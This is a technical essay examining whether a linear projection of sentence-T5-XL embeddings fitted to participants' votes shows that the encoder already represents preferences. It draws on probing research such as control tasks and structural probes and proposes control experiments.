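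A simpler direction, from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, ordered only 71.5% of pairs correctly. Correlated noise could produce this gap, though Tam takes it as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. The successful probe is also a single direction. Suppose one coordinate records party plus the tweet's formality, and another records formality alone. If the two parties' tweets are equally formal on average, their averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the simple direction uses only that coordinate and picks up formality along with party. A fitted probe can subtract the second coordinate and recover party exactly.

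If tweets by the same member appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score higher by recognising that member's writing habits, so its test score may overstate how well it would do on new authors.

### Why a stance label isn't a vote

Unlike a stance label, which describes only a text, a vote depends on both the text and the reader. Suppose a participant who wants the minimum wage raised to $15 immediately compares a statement proposing $15 next year with one proposing $15 in ten years. Both support a rise and might get the same label, but the participant may agree with the first and reject the second. Party is an even coarser guide to these votes, especially on local matters such as traffic.

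A label can also be easy to predict from cues unrelated to opinion. Members of Congress mention their colleagues, their states and their party's slogans, and a probe can use all of these even though someone deciding whether to agree with a proposal may ignore them.

The partisan direction could still serve as a rank-1 preference map without being fitted to votes. Its triplet accuracy would show how much of the disagreement on a topic follows party lines.

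### Where the simple readout is enough

| Study | Features | Readout | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | frozen reward model, already trained on preferences | linear | choices between texts |
| Luo and colleagues | two frozen reward models and a frozen chat model | linear | choices between texts |
| Lee and colleagues | fine-tuned language model, not frozen | small neural network | choices between texts |
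| Chen and colleagues, images | frozen general encoder, and one trained on preferences | small neural network | choices between images |
| Zhu and colleagues | frozen general encoder | small neural network | choices between images |
| Gurgurov and colleagues; Tam | frozen chat model | linear | political label of a text |

Linear readouts work best for a broad division that shows up in many texts, such as party. They also pick up some of the taste people share. On real choices, one linear reward for everyone beat the frozen reward model by 7.0 points on the Reddit summaries and 3.7 on PRISM, and Chen and colleagues' small network beat CLIP-H by 7.9. The 7.3-point gain from Blair and colleagues' projection on the Remesh dialogues is therefore not unusual.

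Readouts work less well for differences between individuals when each person has made only a few choices, and for judgments that depend on fine visual detail. The evidence that preferences can be read from general encoders is also weaker than the number of studies suggests, because no study in the table fits a linear map from a general encoder's features to people's choices. Fitting LoRe's linear readout to PRISM twice, once on a reward model's features and once on an ordinary text encoder's, would show how much of the readout's accuracy depends on the reward model's earlier preference training.

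## Does a successful projection show that the encoder already held the preference signal?

The projection's success shows that sentence-T5-XL held information about stance that a linear map could extract, but not that the encoder represents preferences. Blair and colleagues claim that information about preferences was in the embeddings before any fitting, and that the votes only teach L how to extract it. Their claim can mean three different things.

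### Information, access and representation

The weakest meaning of the claim that the encoder already held the preference signal is that its embeddings contain information that helps predict votes, which is true of nearly any encoder. If no two texts get the same vector, the vector identifies the text and so preserves everything in it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough model with enough training data can then learn any task from the vectors.

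In a stronger sense, the encoder holds the signal if the information is linearly accessible. This means that a few weighted sums of the coordinates, with weights fitted to a modest number of votes, correctly order statements for new people and new texts. An encoder can fail this test even if it preserves every word of a text.

A successful projection does not show that the encoder held the preference signal in the strongest sense, which is that some of its directions record what a person would endorse. The encoder processes only text, so it may record the stance a text takes, while the link between stance and endorsement comes from the votes. If voters on some topic preferred short statements, the same fit would pick out directions that record length, but that would not mean the encoder had contained a preference for brevity.

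The results show that the preference information is present, and they provide good but incomplete evidence that it is linearly accessible in one encoder. They provide very little evidence about whether the encoder represents endorsement itself. A direction that did so should work on any topic, so one could test this by fitting the map to votes on campus protests and using it to score statements about the minimum wage. The eleven fitted maps would allow 110 such tests, but the paper reports none. Blair's team suspects that preferences have one component shared across topics and another that can be recovered only from votes on the topic being scored.

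### The case for the encoder

Before any fitting, approval on Polis and Remesh is already 15 to 20 points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to a participant's own text than for the least similar fifth, so fitting to the votes can't have created this pattern. Differences between conversations could have, because Blair and colleagues pool the datasets and don't make clear whether they drew the fifths separately for each participant. Suppose that texts in one conversation have an average similarity of 0.85 and participants approve of 78% of statements, while in another the figures are 0.75 and 58%. The most similar fifth would then come mostly from the first conversation and the least similar fifth from the second, so approval could differ by 20 points even if similarity had nothing to do with votes within either conversation.

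Triplets avoid this problem, and cosine similarity still beats chance on them, so some of the rise is real. Shared wording could explain it, but so could typicality, since a moderate, conventionally worded statement may be both close to everyone's text and popular with everyone.

With few texts, a linear map can arrange them in many ways even though it can only rotate, stretch and flatten the embedding, so its success is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the statements' embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map sends each statement to any chosen position. Nine of the eleven datasets have fewer statements than the embedding's 768 coordinates, so their embeddings could be linearly independent. A single dimension of the projection could then store an arbitrary score for every statement, whatever the encoder.

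A map could predict newcomers' votes better than chance even if the encoder assigned every text a random direction, so that the embeddings contained nothing about what the texts mean. The inner product of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04. A newcomer's anchor would therefore be nearly orthogonal to every statement, and a map with small weights would put it close to the origin. If popular statements were there too, the map would place newcomers near them and so predict many of their votes correctly.

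On hard triplets, such a map would get only about half right, because both rewrites are new texts with random directions. The projection of sentence-T5-XL gets 81.1% right, which is the best evidence for linear access. The agreeing rewrites share few words with the anchors, and the map has no vocabulary of its own. If it places a demand for secular legislation near a wish to keep religion out of politics, the encoder must have given the two sentences something in common. The 81.1% doesn't measure how much the encoder contributed, though, because a scorer that always favored the majority position could reproduce part of the result on a lopsided topic, as could one that weighted individual words such as "ban" or "freedom".

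### A squared distance for grammar

Researchers who study language models call a small model fitted on frozen features a probe, and they have argued for years about what a successful one proves. One well-known probe uses the same formula as the preference map. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, started from parse trees, which link the words of a sentence by their grammatical relations. They looked for a linear map B of a model's word vectors h such that

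‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree

B plays the part of Lᵀ, word vectors replace text embeddings, and tree distances replace votes. On BERT-large, a language model, the fitted distances recovered 82.5% of the links. To interpret that figure, Hewitt and Manning repeated the fit on poorer features, taken from an older language model called ELMo:

| Features | Links recovered |
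|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo's first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, best layer | 82.5% |

The random layer has the same number of dimensions as ELMo's trained layer, so the 17.2-point gap between them reflects ELMo's training. The probe reaches 59.8% with word vectors and an untrained layer.

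Blair and colleagues have no comparable baseline for the projection. They compare it with cosine similarity on the same encoder, so the 12.4-point gain combines what the projection learned from the votes with what the encoder's features already provided. Separating the two requires fitting the projection on poorer features.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) provides some reassurance about memorisation. When the squared-distance probe was fitted to randomly generated trees, the correlation between fitted and target distances was only 0.24 even on the training sentences, compared with 0.84 for real trees on unseen sentences. In a variant of the probe, random trees took up 399 dimensions and real trees took up 189. But each sentence added a new tree to memorise, whereas a preference map has a fixed pool of statements, sometimes only five.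 The result is therefore more relevant to the larger Remesh dialogues than to the surveys or the Seattle conversation.

### What the nonlinear network shows

Blair and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the linear map, keeping the same squared distance. It scored 4.1 points lower on real votes and 14.6 points lower on hard triplets. They conclude that the embedding is already rich enough that extra flexibility causes overfitting instead of helping.

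Overfitting plausibly explains the network's lower accuracy, but this is weak evidence about the encoder. A network of this kind can closely imitate a linear map, so with unlimited votes and a perfect optimiser it should predict real votes at least as well. Its lower accuracy reflects the amount of data and the fitting procedure. Its results on hard triplets also varied much more between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points against 0.5 for the linear map. If the network matched the linear map on Bowling Green, which has by far the most triplets, that would suggest the other datasets have too few, but the paper reports only the average over datasets and no training accuracy.

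White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, consider it unfair to compare a small linear probe with a large network. They kept the number of weights in the grammar probe the same and changed only the distance. Their best version replaces the squared distance D with

2 − 2e^(−D/2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This recovered more links in all six languages they tried, by 2.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and they infer that the model stores at least part of its grammatical information nonlinearly.

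The formula doesn't support that inference. For any given B, the new distance rises whenever D rises, so both distances rank the word pairs identically. The algorithm that turns distances into a tree uses only their order, so the linear probe with the same B would produce the same tree. The gain must therefore come from how B is fitted. The new distance can't exceed 2, which gives distant word pairs less influence on B.

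For preference maps, this means that changing the fitting objective alone can move accuracy by as much as the 4.1 points the network lost on real votes. A fairer test of linearity would use a polynomial version of the distance, which can change the order without adding weights. When White and colleagues tried one on grammar, it recovered more links than the linear probe in English and Tamil but fewer in the other four languages.

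### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their main example, the probe predicts a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from ELMo's vectors. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

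| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | grammatical links | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

The linear probe and the network are equally accurate on real labels, but the network could have learned almost any set of labels. The bilinear probe is closest in form to the ideal-point scorer, since both multiply two vectors through a fitted matrix. It did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, so a probe can memorise even without a hidden layer.

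For grammar, a projection that works at low rank is some evidence that the encoder already held the signal. Hernandez and Andreas found that part-of-speech tags needed at most ten dimensions, while random tags usually needed 128 or more. Low rank is weaker evidence for votes, because one dimension can be enough to store a popularity score for each statement. The preference map levels off at 10 to 20 dimensions, which would be stronger evidence if a map fitted to scrambled votes levelled off at a different number.

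*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests how to scramble them. It uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers transplant them. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

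With votes, statements take the place of positions. An organiser could shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who cast them, then refit the map. Each statement would keep its approval rate, but the votes would no longer match what the voters had written. If accuracy on the shuffled votes were 72%, the statements' popularity could explain that much of the projection's 77.6% accuracy, and the participants' own texts would explain the other 5.6 points.

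*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a random-tag task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, though other experiments in the same paper gave evidence against that ranking. Shuffling votes within statements is less open to the first objection, because it keeps the real statements, participants and approval rates.

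### How linear is the score?

Lee and Kondor (2026) give a different argument for simple probes in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They prove that, under standard assumptions, if two models with the same kind of final layer always produce the same output scores, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. The coordinates are therefore partly arbitrary, and a family of probes should give the same results after such a change. They then prove that the only finite-dimensional linear spaces of probe scores with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes.

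A degree-1 score for an anchor a and a statement x has the form

u·ψ(a) + v·ψ(x)

where u and v are fitted weights. The first term is the same for every statement, so all participants get the same ranking. Personal preferences therefore need at least degree 2, with products of anchor and statement coordinates. The ideal-point scorer has such products, so the map is linear but the score is quadratic. Lee and Kondor saw a similar need in a task about agreement between two tokens. Adding a single product there raised AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 16.8 to 20.0 points over linear probes.

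The ideal-point scorer also passes their stability test, which the inner-product scorer fails. It passes because a shift cancels when distances are computed, and L can absorb an invertible linear change without increasing in rank. A penalty on large weights would make even the ideal-point scorer depend on the choice of coordinates.

Stability removes one way a probe can be misleading, but it doesn't limit how much the map learns from the votes. A good fit also doesn't show how prominent stance is in the embedding, because L can stretch a direction in which texts barely differ until it dominates the distances. This is how a projection can do so much better on hard triplets than cosine similarity on the same embeddings.

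### Information the encoder never needed

A probe can also find information that the encoder didn't need for its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on an encoder trained this way still distinguished past from present tense 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of unrestricted data.

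Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoder started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of encoder from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So even if a probe finds stance in sentence-T5, the model could have learned it before it was trained as a sentence encoder.

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to show that a model uses it. Hernandez and Andreas applied linear transformations to BERT's last layer that damaged its handling of agreement in nouns and verbs but left most other behaviour intact. A similar test for sentence-T5 would delete the 20 fitted directions from every embedding and check whether cosine similarity became worse at separating paraphrases from contradictions. If the separation hardly changed, stance on that topic would be a by-product of training, though an organiser could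 still use the map.

### Where a signal could have come from

Sentence-T5 could have learned stance in several ways. In its second training stage, Ni and colleagues pushed contradictory sentences apart, and "it should be legal" contradicts "it should be illegal" much as opposing factual statements contradict each other. This may be why cosine similarity does better on hard triplets with sentence-T5-XL than with the other three encoders tested. But people can disagree about a policy without contradicting each other, as when one writes that fossil fuels are cheap and another that the climate is warming.

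Some of the signal may be older. The original T5, from which the encoder comes, trained on labelled language tasks as well as web text, including sentiment and paraphrase data. Ni and colleagues measured what the later stages added, using the smaller Base version and averaging the word vectors to represent each text:

| Base model | Linear classifiers on the embedding | Cosine similarity against human judgments |
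|---|---|---|
| T5 before sentence training | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| After both stages | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| After both stages, from a T5 trained only on web text | 89.8 | 82.9 |

(The first column of results is average accuracy on seven tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The second is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.)

Sentence training greatly improved cosine similarity, but linear classifiers did almost as well without it. Leaving the labelled tasks out of T5's training also made little difference. If preferences behave like sentiment, most of the information the projection uses was already in T5 before any training on contradictions. Fitting the projection to embeddings from all three versions of T5 would test this.

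Encoder size also matters. On real votes, cosine similarity gets 59.9% with sentence-T5-Base, 62.5% with Large and 65.2% with XL. NLI-mpnet comes from another encoder family and was trained on inference pairs. It also gets 59.9%, only 2.1 points more than all-mpnet-base, which has a broader training mix. Training on inference pairs alone therefore can't explain why sentence-T5-XL leads the comparison.

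### One encoder

Blair and colleagues report projection results only for sentence-T5-XL and their fine-tuned version of it. Sentence-T5-XL had the highest accuracy on real votes of the 25 unmodified encoders they compared. They describe the finding as a property of a general-purpose pretrained encoder, which is accurate for this encoder but isn't evidence about pretrained encoders in general. The experiments on other frozen models don't show whether the finding holds more widely, because none combined a general text encoder with a linear map fitted to people's choices.

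BGE-large would be a much harder test because it gets only 6.3% of hard triplets right with cosine similarity. If a projection raised that to 80%, the encoder must already have represented stance in directions that contribute little to cosine similarity. If it reached only 50%, linear access to stance would seem to be specific to certain encoders.

### The experiments that would decide

The existing safeguards, such as the split by participant and the unseen rewrites, don't isolate the encoder's contribution. Blair and colleagues shuffled labels only to check the participant clusters and swapped them only in the synthetic data for fine-tuning, and the paper has no fitted baseline on a weaker encoder. The missing experiments use the same votes and the same rank-20 fit:

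| Change | If accuracy stays high | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts replace the embeddings | Votes and vocabulary are enough | The encoder adds information about meaning |
| The encoder has random weights | The fit doesn't need a trained encoder | Training supplied the information |
| BGE-large or all-mpnet-base replaces sentence-T5-XL | Linear access is common | It depends on the encoder |
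| Each test participant gets someone else's anchor | The map mostly ignores what people wrote | The map uses the anchor |
| The test statements are absent from fitting | The map reads what statements say | The map had memorised statements |

Word counts may do well on real votes, because people who agree often use the same words. The comparison on hard triplets would be more informative. A map fitted to word counts can't place a word that never appeared in the training texts, whereas an encoder can put an unfamiliar phrase near a familiar one with a similar meaning.

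Comparing encoders only by final accuracy could mislead. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. An encoder that keeps texts more distinct could likewise make it easier to memorise which statements are popular, so each encoder needs its own shuffled-vote control. Learning curves would also help, because a map that works after 50 triplets has had less chance to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that similarly accounts for how hard a task is to learn from the representation, as well as the final accuracy.

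Holding out statements uses up data quickly, because both statements in a test triplet have to be new. In the campus-protest dialogue, the test participants provide roughly 6,600 triplets. If a researcher set aside 30% of the statements at random, about 9% of those triplets (roughly 600) would contain two unseen statements, and about half of the training triplets would remain for the fit. This would leave enough data for a useful test on the Remesh dialogues and Bowling Green, but not on a survey with five statements.
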